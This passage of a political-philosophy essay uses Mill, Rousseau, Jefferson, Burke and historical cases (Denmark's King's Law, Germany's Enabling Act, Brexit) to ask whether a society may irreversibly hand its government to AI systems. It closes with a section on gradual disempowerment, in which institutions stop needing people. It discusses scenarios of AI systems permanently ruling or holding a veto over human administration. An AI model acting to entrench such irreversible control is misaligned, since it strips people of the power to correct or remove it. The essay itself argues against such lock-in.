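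The slave and Ulysses also differ in how well they can judge. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Mill's evidence argument doesn't require them to trust the Ulysses at the mast, even though only he has heard the song. The argument gives most weight to judgments based on present experience, but Mill does not defer to someone who is delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect, and the song puts Ulysses in that state. The slave is not under any spell. After three years he knows what slavery is like, which he did not know when he agreed to it, so his later judgment is the better one.

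The comparison with Ulysses supports voters binding themselves to an AI government now only if there is some reason to expect later voters' judgment to be impaired. Wanting their power back would not show that later voters were foolish, because they might want it back for the same reason the slave wants his freedom back.

### Constitutions that nobody may amend

The social theorist Jon Elster examines political self-binding in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which shares its title with Pelc's essay. He reports that many writers see constitutions as a way for a political community to protect itself against its own predictable tendency to make unwise decisions. The comparison with Ulysses is imperfect, partly because a constitution also binds people who never consented to it.

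Elster quotes an early version of the idea from the philosopher Spinoza, who pointed out that even the kings of Persia, whom their subjects worshipped as gods, could not repeal an established law. Spinoza refers to the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, in which King Darius's officials persuade him to sign a decree against praying to anyone but the king. When they catch his favourite, Daniel, praying to God, Darius tries all day to save him, but he cannot change the decree and has to send him to the lions. Even a commitment that removes a single option can turn out badly if the person making it does not foresee what it will require.

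The best-known modern example is Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, which forbids amendments that affect the principles in Articles 1 and 20, however large the parliamentary majority for them. Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20, as set out in *Basic Rights*, a poster from the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), makes Germany a democratic and social federal state and declares that "all state authority is derived from the people". In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court called this ban an "insurmountable limit to any future political development" and explained it as a reaction to past experience of liberal orders that eroded gradually or broke down suddenly.

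Parts of the clause remove particular options, such as amending the constitution to abolish federalism or bring back the monarchy. But its democratic core protects the people's power to change almost everything else. The Federal Constitutional Court held that citizens must not be subject to a political authority "that they cannot escape" and whose decisions they cannot influence. It reasoned similarly about the powers Germany transfers to the European Union. These transfers must in principle be revocable, and neither the Union nor its other members may prevent Germany from leaving. The Court asked almost the same question as Mill about who can end the arrangement.

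Article 79(3), which lawyers call the "eternity clause", may not bind the people for ever, because Article 146 confirms their right to adopt a new constitution. According to the Court, Germany could join a European federal state, and so irrevocably transfer sovereignty, only if the people decided on it directly. The Court did not settle whether dignity, freedom and equality would limit the people even when they were making a new constitution. Its reasoning implies that the German parliament could not irrevocably hand the state over to AI systems, though the Court was not considering AI. Whether the German people could do so themselves is part of the question the Court left open.

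### One option or the power to revise

The cases of Ulysses, the slave and the German constitution suggest a test for any permanent commitment, although Mill does not state it. The test is whether the commitment removes one option or the general power to revise. One can apply it by asking what people who came to regret the commitment could still change without permission from whoever holds power under it. The test gives different results for three imagined AI arrangements, although all three are permanent.

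One case is an AI system that permanently controls a single narrow task. A coastal country might put an AI in charge of its flood barriers, with no way for anyone to override its decisions about when to close them. If people came to dislike how the AI did this, they could not take the task back. But they could move the port, build on higher ground, compensate the shipping companies and vote out the government that had agreed to the scheme. Because this lock-in removes only one future choice, the country has not given up its liberty, and the purpose argument does not count against the scheme. The evidence argument still gives the country a good reason to keep an override, because the AI's continued control of the barriers would not show that anyone still wanted it.

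A task may be less narrow than it looks. The AI might be able to extend its own remit, for instance by deciding that flood safety requires control of the power stations and then of the police. German law guards against this by forbidding the state to give the European Union the power to decide on its own powers. Some tasks also bring control over other matters. An AI that permanently commanded the army would have only one function, but it could use force to impose its decisions on everything else. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release about the same judgment, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), lists areas in which transfers of power must be interpreted narrowly, including criminal law, the use of force by the police and military, basic decisions about revenue and spending, social policy, schools and the media. Under the test, permanent AI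 control of the army would count as removing the general power to revise, even though it formally removes only one option.

If AI systems permanently ruled over everything, people would by definition have lost the power to revise that arrangement. They might still choose their jobs, friends and religion, and might have more freedom in daily life than many people have now. But they would keep these choices only as long as the AI allowed it, as a slave with a kind master keeps his free afternoons. Here lock-in removes future choice in the way Mill objected to. People would still be there to regret the decision, but they could do nothing about it unless the AI agreed.

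A third possibility is an AI that permanently enforces only a human right to decide. It would make no laws and run no services, but it would stop any parliament, general or other AI that tried to take away people's power to govern themselves. Such an AI could solve the problem of how to make a constitution binding. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks what could serve as Ulysses's ropes for a political community, since it is puzzling why a popular president should obey constitutional limits that stand in the way. A constitution usually holds because enough powerful people choose to uphold it, but the AI would uphold it whatever they chose.

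This arrangement, as described, passes the test because it removes only the option of giving up the power to choose and protects the rest. Like Mill's court, it does not let people end their own freedom. But the court only refuses to help the master, whereas the AI would have to stop people by force. To do so reliably, it would need to be stronger than any army, and then only its own restraint would keep it from ruling over everything.

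The AI guard would also have to judge what counts as giving up the right to decide. If voters chose to delegate taxation to another AI for thirty years, or to join a federation they could not leave, the guard would have to rule on whether they were exercising that right or abandoning it. The German Constitutional Court makes similar rulings, but Germans can change its judges over time and can adopt a new constitution. Nobody could replace the AI guard or correct its interpretation. If it came to treat more and more decisions as threats to self-government, people would gradually lose the power to revise their choices, which it was supposed to protect.

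The guard's designers could let people dismiss it, perhaps by two referendums held ten years apart. People could then remove a guard that misread its task, but a determined majority could also dismiss the guard and then hand control to an AI ruler. A permanent guard avoids that danger only by being an authority that people cannot remove. It would have to interpret its task correctly for as long as it lasted to protect people's future choices rather than take them away.

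## From one person's choice to a whole society's

The slavery contract troubles Mill's readers because it binds only the seller, so refusing to enforce it looks paternalistic. If the seller had also sold his brother, a court would not need a theory of paternalism to justify refusing. Handing a society's decisions to AI is close to selling the brother, because it also gives away the decisions of people who have not agreed. Mill, Rousseau, Jefferson and Burke never discussed such a case, so applying their arguments to AI is a reconstruction.

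### Who a handover binds

Suppose a country holds a referendum on permanently handing its government to AI systems. Seventy per cent of adults vote, and sixty per cent of those voters choose yes, so the winning side is 42 per cent of adults. If children make up a little over a fifth of the population, the yes voters are about a third of the people who will live under the result on the first day. People born later will also live under it without having voted.

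In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says it is misleading to talk of the people's power over themselves, because those who exercise the power are not always those who have to obey it. So-called self-government is the government "of each by all the rest", and the will of the people means in practice the will of its largest or most active part. In the last chapter he adds that a person's freedom to run his own life does not cover what he does "in acting for another", even if he claims that the other's affairs are his own. Mill had husbands and fathers in mind, but a majority that votes away a minority's future is also acting for others.

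Scholars, including Brink, Ten, Feinberg and Arneson, still disagree about whether Mill's theory allows society to void an agreement that harms only the person who makes it, as the slavery contract does. Handing control to AI by majority vote violates the rights of people who never agreed to it, which is a much less controversial reason for refusing to uphold the decision, and one that all four can accept.

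The harm principle covers only harm, and an AI government might leave a dissenter richer and safer. Whether the principle protects him may therefore depend on whether losing a say in government is itself a harm. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill calls it a personal injustice to deny someone a voice in affairs that concern him as much as they concern anyone else, unless this prevents greater evils. He thought that people degrade a man, whether he knows it or not, when they take "unlimited power to regulate his destiny" without consulting him. Mill would have given extra votes to the educated and none to people who could not read or who lived on poor relief. But he rejected any system that permanently closed the vote to some adults, and a handover would, in effect, permanently close it to all of them.

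Every law binds dissenters, but an irreversible handover would also deny them any chance to undo it. A motorist who opposed a new speed limit still has to obey it, but she can campaign against it, and Parliament can repeal it if enough people come to agree with her. By taking part in elections, voters accept losing on decisions that they may later help to reverse, which does not commit them to accepting a handover. A majority that voted for one would use power it holds only until the next election to settle all the elections after that.

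Supporters of a handover could also appeal to the harm principle, which allows force only to prevent harm to others. They might argue that human governments start wars and neglect pandemics, and that AI rulers would prevent these harms. This argument could justify giving AI systems a great deal of authority. To justify an irreversible handover, supporters would also have to show that the protection would fail if people kept the power to take that authority back.

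### Children and people not yet born

Writers before Mill had already reasoned from one person's choice to a whole people's. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius defended absolute monarchy by arguing that if a man can make himself a master's slave, a people can submit to a king in the same way. Jean-Jacques Rousseau replied in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a man cannot give himself away, and that even if he could, he could not give away his children, because they are born free and their liberty belongs to them. While they are too young to decide, Rousseau wrote, their father may make arrangements for their safety and welfare, but he may not hand them over irrevocably and without conditions.

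Rousseau concluded that an arbitrary government could be legitimate only if every generation were free to accept or reject it, but that it would then no longer be arbitrary. Similarly, if each generation could refuse AI rule, it would be delegation, no matter how much the AI decided.

Mill had a similar view of parents. He complained that people treat a man's children as if they were "literally, and not metaphorically, a part of himself", and he wanted the state to keep a close watch on any power it let one person hold over another. He also thought we can wrong someone who does not exist yet. He called it a crime against a child to bring that child into the world without the ordinary chances of a desirable life.

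This remark covers only lives that are likely to go badly, and lives under AI rule might go well. A handover would also affect who meets whom and when they have children, so many of the people born under it would not otherwise have existed and could hardly say that it had made them worse off. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a couple who intend to have no children until a rich man pays them to conceive a child and deliver it to him as a slave. The child owes its existence to the contract and may find its life worth living. The master still wrongs the child each day he keeps it as a slave, because he could free it. People born under AI rule could make the same complaint about being shut out of government, even if they would not have existed without the handover.

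### Mill on dead founders

Mill had considered how far the dead may bind the living in disputes about endowments, which are gifts of land or money that support a school, church or charity after the giver's death. His 1833 essay "The Right and Wrong of State Interference with Corporation and Church Property" defended the state's right to redirect them. According to *Perpetual Foundations* (2020), a blog post about the essay and its modern admirers, Mill did not object to endowments that could always be turned to new uses. The post also describes his argument as part of a political fight with the Church of England, which was using its wealth to resist reforms he supported.

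By 1869 few people still disputed the state's right to change an endowment's purpose. In *Endowments*, Mill mocks the "superstition" that let a man who owned some land five hundred years ago decide its use for as long as the nation lasted. The same law let owners tie up property for their own families for only one generation. Most of the essay, however, defends endowments against reformers who wanted public control from the start. Mill valued eccentric founders because they try things that a majority would never pay for. The public jeered at one man who left money for a hospital for sick animals, which Mill thought would be highly useful. He therefore wanted the law to protect a founder's wishes for a fixed term, perhaps fifty or a hundred years, after which the state could change the purpose entirely. The Spectator accepted the principle in *Mr Mill on Endowments* but thought thirty to forty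 years would be ample.

So Mill thought the dead may sometimes bind the living, but only as far as a founder could foresee. He objected to gifts for "an unborn individual whom they cannot know" or for public purposes too far in the future for anyone to judge. This resembles his evidence argument against the slavery contract, which binds a person before he has had the experience that would tell him whether to agree to it. If Mill would trust a founder's judgment over one fund for only about a century, he could hardly have trusted a single generation's judgment over all government for ever.

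A defender of AI rule could answer that a founder's will stays the same as the world changes, while an AI ruler could adjust its policies every day to what living people need. This meets the complaint about outdated purposes. But the people who vote for a handover cannot know how the AI will judge things in two hundred years, and their vote permanently makes it the judge. Its power might also grow. According to *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, a journal article on perpetual trusts, a charitable trust's investment returns also come under the dead founder's wishes. An AI government that invested the country's wealth could similarly end up controlling far more than voters had given it.

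*Perpetual Foundations* criticises Mill for focusing on the dead when his real opponents were living clergymen who depended on the endowments. Redirecting an endowment takes power from some living people and gives it to others. This is a fair point about Mill's politics, but it matters which living people get the power. At the end of Mill's fixed term, control would pass to a state whose voters could remove the government. After an irreversible handover to AI, no such body would be left to take control back.

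### Jefferson and Burke

Thomas Jefferson wanted a much stricter limit than Mill. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he called it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning they may use it and enjoy its fruits but not destroy it. He thought generations were related to one another as independent nations are. Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, observes that this makes control by the dead look like colonial rule. He adds that people tolerate their fellow citizens' choices partly because those citizens have to tolerate theirs. Later generations don't have this reason to tolerate earlier generations' choices, since they cannot impose anything on them in return.

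Jefferson also tried to calculate how long a generation's authority lasts. Using mortality tables, he worked out that half the adults alive on any given day would be dead in eighteen years and eight months. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years, and that no generation should run up debts it could not repay in that time. Madison replied that the living inherit improvements as well as burdens, and may fairly owe something for the improvements. He also feared that if laws kept expiring, nobody's property would be secure.

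Lechterman does not go as far as Jefferson. He accepts that people may direct some resources after their deaths, but objects to that control to the extent that they could not soundly judge conditions far in the future. This is nearly Mill's position on endowments.

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, in which the living are temporary possessors who must not waste what they will pass on. He also defended Parliament's declaration of 1689, which submitted the English and their "heirs and posterities for ever" to a new line of monarchs. Thomas Paine answered him in *Rights of Man* (1791) by comparing the binding of later generations to slavery. He wrote that man has no property in man, and that no generation has property in the generations that follow.

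Burke's view would forbid the first generation to hand control to AI, because the living would be giving away something they held in trust. A century later, though, the AI government would be an inherited institution, and Burke's respect for such institutions would be a reason to leave it alone. Jefferson would let each generation reject the AI government, but his rule would also cancel many useful laws. Mill's view of endowments avoids both problems because it lets earlier people bind later ones for a time, provided that someone living can eventually change the arrangement.

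### A unanimous vote

The hardest case for the argument from third parties is a handover that every adult fully understands and votes for. Just before the slavery passage, Mill says that any number of people may settle by mutual agreement the things that concern only themselves. As far as the adults are concerned, a unanimous handover is such an agreement. At least on the day of the vote, none of them can complain that others bound them against their will, so an objection on their behalf would have to come from the slavery argument.

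In a normal population, though, the handover would never be purely self-regarding. In a simplified country where everyone lives to eighty and can vote from eighteen, with equal numbers of people at every age, more than a fifth of the population is too young to vote on the handover, and more children are born soon afterwards. After thirty-one years, half of the adults never voted on it, and after sixty-two years everyone who did is dead.

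Asking people to confirm the handover when they turned eighteen would be only an opinion poll if refusing made no difference. If enough refusals could end AI rule, the handover would be reversible, which makes it delegation. Letting people move to a territory that humans still governed would help more. Staying would then be some evidence of consent, though weak evidence if leaving meant losing one's family and work. David Hume made this objection to the idea that people consent to a government by remaining in its country. He compared a poor peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

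A handover could be purely self-regarding only in a community without children. Imagine five hundred retired people who settle on an empty island and unanimously give an AI permanent control of it, with no way to leave. The slavery argument is then the only one available against the handover, and the settlers resemble Mill's seller. A settler who changes her mind in the third year is stuck, as the slave is. If all five hundred change their minds, their claim is stronger than the slave's, because every human party to the agreement would be willing to release the others, which Mill thought people should be able to do. Even if the AI counted as a party with interests of its own, Mill's doubts about contracts that allow no withdrawal would still apply.

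### What every generation leaves to the next

People constantly bind their successors without asking them, by borrowing money, agreeing borders and building cities that will stand for centuries. If this is acceptable, opponents of handing control to AI have to explain why a handover would be worse.

A later government can renegotiate a debt or refuse to pay it, agree new borders with its neighbours, and pull down buildings, although any of these may be very difficult or expensive. Some inheritances are irreversible, such as the extinction of a species or nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for thousands of years. But later people can still decide how to guard the waste and what to do about the damage. These inheritances make some of their choices worse or more expensive, whereas an irreversible handover would leave the choices to AI.

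The line is not perfectly sharp, because a heavy enough debt can leave a country with little to decide. In 1825 France sent warships to make Haiti compensate the former slaveholders for what they had lost when it became independent. Haitians were still paying off the resulting loans in 1947, several generations later. But people condemn this debt largely because Haitians had so little power to refuse it, which is also the objection to a handover.

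Refusing a handover also affects later generations, who will grow up without whatever an AI government would have given them. But they could still choose AI rule for themselves, while people born after a handover could not choose to end it. The exception would be if waiting meant there were no later generations, for example because only an AI government could prevent a war that would kill everyone.

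### Whether a society can be enslaved

A slave has a will that his master can override. A society has many members who want different things, and it may not have a will of its own. If it does not, saying that a society enslaves itself may be only a figure of speech. Mill gives this objection some support when he says that self-government means the government of each person by all the rest. A citizen whom everyone else already governs does not seem to have the kind of freedom that a slave gives up.

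One can restate the argument in terms of each member's share in collective decisions, so it does not depend on a collective will. A share is the ability to vote, stand for office and organise with others to change who governs.

1. Collective decisions control much of each member's life, and a share in making and changing them is part of his protection.
2. A handover permanently ends every member's share.
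3. A person may perhaps give up his own share, but he has no right to give up anyone else's.
4. In any society with dissenters or children, some members have not given up theirs.
5. So a handover takes from these members something that nobody else had the right to give away.

One person's share of control over a society may be worth little. Nozick raised this doubt in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with his Tale of the Slave. A brutal master becomes kinder, and later lets his slaves work in the city and keep most of their wages. Then he lets ten thousand of them decide by vote what everyone must do, including one man who has no vote. Eventually they let him vote too, but his vote matters only if the others are tied. Nozick asks at which step the man stopped being a slave. If he never did, handing control to AI would only give voters a different master, possibly a better one.

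The last step changes very little for this man alone. But by the end of the story, the ten thousand and one people together have nobody above them, and any majority of them can change the rules. A vote is worth having because it can combine with other votes. After a handover, even ten thousand votes together could not overturn the AI's decision.

This reply is weaker for a minority that the majority always outvotes. Its members are unlikely to change anything by voting, and they might reasonably prefer a fair AI to hostile neighbours. Mill feared the tyranny of the majority for similar reasons and wanted firm limits on what majorities may do. A mistreated minority has a strong claim to such limits, and perhaps to AI systems that help enforce them. But that claim would not entitle it to give away everyone else's share in government, or its own children's.

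## What a society needs in order to withdraw authority

The main objection to comparing a handover of control to AI with selling oneself into slavery is that societies have often taken back powers they gave away. France and Russia abolished their monarchies, and dozens of colonies became independent of empires that had meant to keep them. Death is irreversible, and a slave whose master has the law on his side may never escape, but a society that regrets an arrangement seems more able to undo it.

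The objection is strongest on the question of enforcement. Courts and police can hold a slave to his promise, but a people that vows to obey a ruler forever usually has only itself to enforce the vow. A society also lasts much longer than a person. A slave has a few decades in which to escape, while a people can fail to remove its ruler in one century and succeed in the next, when nobody alive made the original promise. On this view a society cannot really sell itself, because it can reverse the bad decision later, though perhaps much later.

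A handover is by definition a transfer of power that people cannot reverse by their own action, so the objection must be that transfers hardly ever become handovers, whatever their makers intended. To test this empirical claim, we have to ask what made past reversals possible.

### Five conditions

The following list is a reconstruction, which neither Mill nor his critics set out. To withdraw authority, a society needs:

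1. **A legal right to withdraw**, such as an election, an expiry date or an exit clause.
2. **Knowledge that something is wrong.** People have to be able to find out how the holder is using its power.
3. **Power to make the holder yield**, whether by force, by strikes, by withholding money or because officials stop obeying.
4. **People or institutions able to take over**, so that taxes, courts and hospitals still work afterwards.
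5. **Enough agreement to act.** Many people have to want the change at the same time, and each has to know that the others want it.

If the conditions are independent, meaning that whether one holds makes no difference to whether the others do, the chance that a society can withdraw authority is the product of the five separate chances:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

If five conditions each have a 0.9 chance of being met, the product is 0.59. At 0.8 each, it is only 0.33, so a society that is fairly well prepared in every respect would fail about two times out of three. One weak condition can lower the product as much as moderate weakness in all five, since four conditions at 0.9 and one at 0.5 also give 0.33. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such chances for a real government.

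Having many generations in which to withdraw authority helps the objector's case, but less so if the chance of success falls over time. A society with an independent one-in-three chance in each generation would have about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five generations. This calculation assumes that the chance stays the same, but a generation that has lost its newspapers, courts and experienced officials cannot pass them on.

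### Why the conditions fail together

In practice, each condition helps to maintain the others. A newspaper can expose a corrupt minister only if the courts protect its editor. People who are angry about the minister need newspapers, parties or unions to find out that others are angry too. Parties and unions also train people who could replace the minister.

This dependence makes it more likely that all five conditions hold, but it also makes it more likely that all five fail. Suppose each condition has a 0.8 chance of holding. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.33, and all five fail in only about one case in three thousand. A society that could not withdraw authority would then nearly always have something left to rebuild with. A free press, for example, could campaign for a lost legal right. If the conditions always hold or fail together, the chance that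 all five hold rises to 0.8, but all five fail in one case in five, and later generations then have nothing to start from.

A ruler who wants to stay in power has a reason to attack every condition, starting with the easiest to destroy. But the conditions can also decay together without anyone intending it. If a system works well for thirty years, people stop checking it, ministers cut the spare staff, and nobody campaigns to keep a power that nobody expects to use. The benefits office that can no longer decide a claim without its AI system could have become dependent in this way.

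### Denmark's law for a thousand generations

Denmark had Europe's only written constitution for an absolute monarchy, and its makers meant it to be permanent. In 1660 the country was in ruins after two wars with Sweden, and King Frederick III was popular because he had stayed in Copenhagen during the Swedish siege. Until then the nobility had elected each king and made him sign a charter that protected its privileges. *The Image of Crisis in the Danish Sovereignty Act* (Gottschalck, 2025) recounts that the clergy and townsmen wanted to end those privileges and offered Frederick a hereditary crown. When the nobles refused, he locked the city gates and put the army on alert, and the nobles gave in after a few days.

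In January 1661 the king sent the estates' representatives a document to sign, which to their surprise gave him absolute power as well. His secretaries had written it in the representatives' name, declaring that the representatives were acting "unforced" and "voluntarily". Nobody asked the peasants, who were about 80 per cent of the population. In *Travels in Denmark*, the English traveller Coxe thought that the clergy and townsmen had let their resentment of the nobles carry them away. He argued that they could have protected themselves against both king and nobles by keeping lawmaking and taxation in the hands of the estates.

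The King's Law of 1665 confirmed the arrangement "for a thousand generations". In Coxe's summary, the king could annul any law except this one, which "must remain irrevocable". According to Kongernes Samling's *The Royal Statutes*, it left him only three duties: to worship as the Lutheran confession prescribed, to keep the kingdom undivided and not to diminish his own power. The government did not publish the law until 1709, so most Danes lived for over forty years under a permanent constitution they could not read.

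The law lasted a little under 184 years. Its end began with a concession described in Aarhus University's *Revolution, constitutional struggles and mass politics*. In 1831, after a revolution in Paris, the king set up assemblies to advise him, hoping to prevent a strong opposition from forming. Only 3 per cent of the population could vote for them, and he could ignore their advice. But they gave people a place to discuss how the state should work, and newspapers spread the discussion despite fines and confiscations. Reformers could not legally form political associations, so they founded educational and single-issue ones.

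In January 1848 Christian VIII died, and his successor, Frederik VII, lacked both the skills and the wish to rule as an absolute monarch. After a revolution in Paris, about 2,500 people met in a Copenhagen theatre on 20 March to demand a free constitution. Two days later the king received a letter from Kiel, concluded that his duchies of Schleswig and Holstein were in open rebellion, and sent for the opposition's leaders. He soon declared that he considered himself a constitutional king. Voters elected most of a constituent assembly that October, and on 5 June 1849 it adopted a constitution modelled partly on those of Belgium and Norway. The National Museum of Denmark's *Absolute monarchy (1660-1848)* calls this a "peaceful revolution", which is true of Copenhagen, though the duchies were at war until 1850.

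By 1848 the Danes had knowledge, capable leaders, enough agreement and some power to press the king. They never had a legal right to withdraw his authority, because the King's Law forbade even the king to give up his power. He gave it up anyway, and the rest of the state went along. The legal right therefore seems less essential than the other conditions. A society without that right can still withdraw authority if the ruler consents, or if officials accept a revolution as valid.

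Denmark is good evidence for the objection, since a law that claimed to be irrevocable was later revoked. But most people who lived under that law died before then. The reversal also depended a lot on the ruler being human. One king died and his successor did not want absolute power, so the Danes were partly like a slave whose new master does not want to own him.

### Germany's four-year limit

Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 was supposed to be temporary. It let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, the Reichstag, even if they departed from the constitution. Article 5 set the Act to lapse on 1 April 1937, or sooner if another cabinet took office, and Article 2 barred the cabinet from affecting the Reichstag as an institution. The Act needed a two-thirds majority, and Hitler was still 31 votes short after eliminating the Communists, according to German History in Documents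 and Information's *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*. He therefore won over the Centre Party and falsely assured the deputies that he would use his new powers only in emergencies. The arrest of many opponents, who could not vote as a result, also helped him, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

The government then destroyed the conditions for withdrawing this authority. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Gleichschaltung* dates the steps. A decree of 28 February had already suspended free speech and due process. A law of 7 April dismissed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, including judges, teachers and professors. The government abolished the trade unions in May and outlawed every party except Hitler's on 14 July. In September it created a chamber that decided who could work in the press, radio and the arts. In about seven months Germans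 had lost most of their means of learning what the government was doing, organising against it and replacing it.

In 1937 the Enabling Act still had an expiry date and the Reichstag still met, but all its members were National Socialists. *Extension of the “Enabling Act”*, from the same documentary archive, records that they extended the Act that year and again in 1939, and that Hitler made it permanent by decree in 1943. The time limit could protect Germans only while somebody was able to refuse an extension.

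The dictatorship ended with Germany's defeat in war. In September 1945, more than four months after the surrender, the commanders of the four occupying powers signed the Allied Control Council's *Law No 1 from the Control Council for Germany* (1945), which repealed the laws on which the Nazi regime was based, listing the Enabling Act first. The Danes themselves ended a law that had been declared permanent, whereas Germany's nominally temporary law lasted until foreign armies had conquered the country.

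An objector could reply that twelve years is not long, and that the Germans might eventually have removed the regime themselves. Nobody can rule this out, and the Portuguese did remove their dictatorship in 1974, after more than four decades. But army officers overthrew the Portuguese dictatorship, so its removal depended on the regime's need to rely on people who could turn against it.

### What it cost Britain to leave the European Union

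When Britain left the European Union, all five conditions held. A treaty gave every member the right to leave, and the British press had argued about membership for decades. The Union had no army that could force a member to stay. Britain already had its own parliament, courts and civil service. In June 2016, about 52 per cent of voters chose to leave.

Even so, leaving was slow. Britain did not formally leave until January 2020, and NBER's *Measuring Brexit's Economic Toll on the United Kingdom* dates the end of the whole process to 2023. The referendum had produced a majority for leaving but not enough agreement on what should follow, and in 2019 the House of Commons rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times. The Union had also handled Britain's trade negotiations since the 1970s, so Britain had to rebuild the expertise to conduct its own.

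Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, used national statistics and a survey of firms to estimate that by the end of 2025 leaving the European Union had reduced Britain's gross domestic product by 6 to 8 per cent, investment by 12 to 13 per cent, and employment and productivity by 3 to 4 per cent each. The losses built up gradually. Forecasts made around the time of the vote were fairly accurate for the first years but underestimated the losses over the decade. Springford and Spisak (2026), in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*, estimated that leaving had reduced exports to the Union by about 12 per cent and imports from it by about 16 per cent.

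All such estimates compare Britain with an imaginary Britain that stayed in the EU, and the pandemic and the rise in energy prices make the comparison harder. In *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, Jessop doubts that employment would have been as much as 4 per cent higher without Brexit. Unemployment has averaged little more than 4 per cent since 2016, so most of the extra workers would have had to come from people who were not looking for work. Springford and Spisak accept that the size of each effect is debatable but think the direction is not.

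A society can have a secure power to withdraw authority and still find it expensive to use, as Britain did when it left the European Union. The expense does not prove that leaving was a mistake, since people may reasonably pay to govern themselves. Springford and Spisak stress that British firms had spent more than four decades building their supply chains around the European market. The Union had never run Britain's police, hospitals or income tax. If another body had run all of these for forty years, taking them back would presumably cost far more, and if the cost were high enough, no government would exercise its right to leave.

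### Mill on officials whom nobody can replace

Mill saw that a people can win a revolution and still not change how it is governed. Near the end of *On Liberty*, he imagines a country in which the government runs everything that needs organisation and employs all the ablest people. If the public loses patience and rises, someone new "vaults into the seat" and gives orders to the same officials. Mill writes that everything then goes on much as before, "nobody else being capable of taking their place". The rebels have knowledge, agreement and enough power to remove the ruler, but they lack the fourth condition, people able to take over the officials' work.

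A ruler can be just as helpless. Mill gives the example of Russia, where the Czar could send any one official to Siberia but could not govern without the officials as a body, or against their will. Although he had every legal right to overrule them, they had a "tacit veto" on each of his decrees because they could decline to carry it out.

Mill thought this danger grew as the administration improved. When officials are incompetent, able people outside the government can criticise or replace them, but when the government recruits all the talent in the country, nobody outside has the experience to judge its work. In the *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill calls nothing "more dangerous to human welfare" than high ability inside a governing body while ability outside it is starved. He compares the result to shepherds governing sheep, except that rulers have a weaker interest than a shepherd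 in whether the flock thrives. He sees intelligence, activity and public spirit among the governed as the only security against "political slavery", and expects these to become harder to maintain as life grows safer and easier.

His counterexample was the Americans, who he thought could improvise a government if left without one. He thought the French had a similar ability in military matters, because so many of them had served in the army that every popular revolt included people fit to lead it. Mill was certain that a people with this ability in all its affairs would be free and would never let anyone enslave it by seizing the central administration. Germany in 1933 suggests he was too confident. Few countries had more trained officials, unions, parties and clubs, but these did not keep it free, because the government broke them up before they acted together. The ability to take over is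 necessary, but it does not make up for lacking the other conditions.

The officials' veto can also protect the public. In March 1920 a German official named Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with the help of rebel troops and declared himself chancellor. Many civil servants refused to work for him, workers went on a general strike, and he gave up after four days. Rulers have needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, and the chance that they would refuse has limited what any ruler could do. If a state's administration consisted of AI systems, those systems would hold the veto.

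### Nobody outside to help

A society that handed over control could be worse off than Mill's slave in one respect, because it might have no outsiders to free it. Outsiders can free a slave, as Parliament did in the British colonies, and they have ended the rule of governments that their subjects could not remove, as the Allies did in Germany. Norway was under the Danish absolute monarchy until 1814, when a peace treaty forced the king to give it up after Denmark had fought on the losing side in the Napoleonic Wars. The Norwegians adopted their own constitution on 17 May, as Aarhus University describes, and were free of absolutism 35 years before the Danes.

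Without invading, outsiders can partly make up for a society's lack of knowledge, power or people trained to govern. Events in Paris encouraged the Danish reformers, and other countries' constitutions gave them models to copy. Exiles can publish abroad what a censor forbids at home, and people who can see how those in neighbouring countries live can compare their own government with others.

If all of humanity handed control to AI systems, there would be no outside country left to lend an army, a free press or experienced human officials. After two or three generations, no living person would have seen human beings govern themselves, so people would find it hard to judge what they had given up. Some past reversals succeeded only because outsiders supplied what was missing, so the historical evidence for the objection makes a worldwide handover look easier to reverse than it would be.

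Outside help is the last resort for people who can no longer help themselves, but it has never been reliable. Foreign powers often ignore an oppressed people, and they sometimes side with the oppressor or become oppressors themselves. Germany's liberation came only through a war that killed tens of millions. If a single country handed over control, the rest of the world might still be able to help it. A worldwide handover would remove that last resort, and people could hope only that a rival AI system would free them. They would then depend on that system's goodwill.

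## How authority given to AI systems could become permanent

No country has yet handed its government to AI systems, so nobody has seen such delegation become permanent. The reasons for thinking this could happen come from economics, a mathematical model of group decisions, and studies of much smaller changes, such as the effect on doctors' skills when AI helps them look for growths in the bowel. The possible mechanisms would damage different parts of a society's ability to take authority back.

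### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another reason is that these institutions depend on human work and thought, so they fail if they neglect people for too long. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

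In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of gross domestic product and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so people do most of the producing and buying. An accountant can buy coffee at a café because a firm needs her work and pays her for it. If an AI system does the work for less, the firm stops paying her, though nobody intends to harm her, and the café loses a customer.

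A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to give its citizens a say than one funded by taxes on wages, which needs them to be healthy, educated and willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even history's worst regimes depended on people, which gave those people some influence and brought the regimes down when they could not meet basic needs. The general strike against Kapp in 1920 was powerful because Berlin could not run without its workers. If AI systems had run the trams, power stations and ministries, the strike would have done very little to weaken him.

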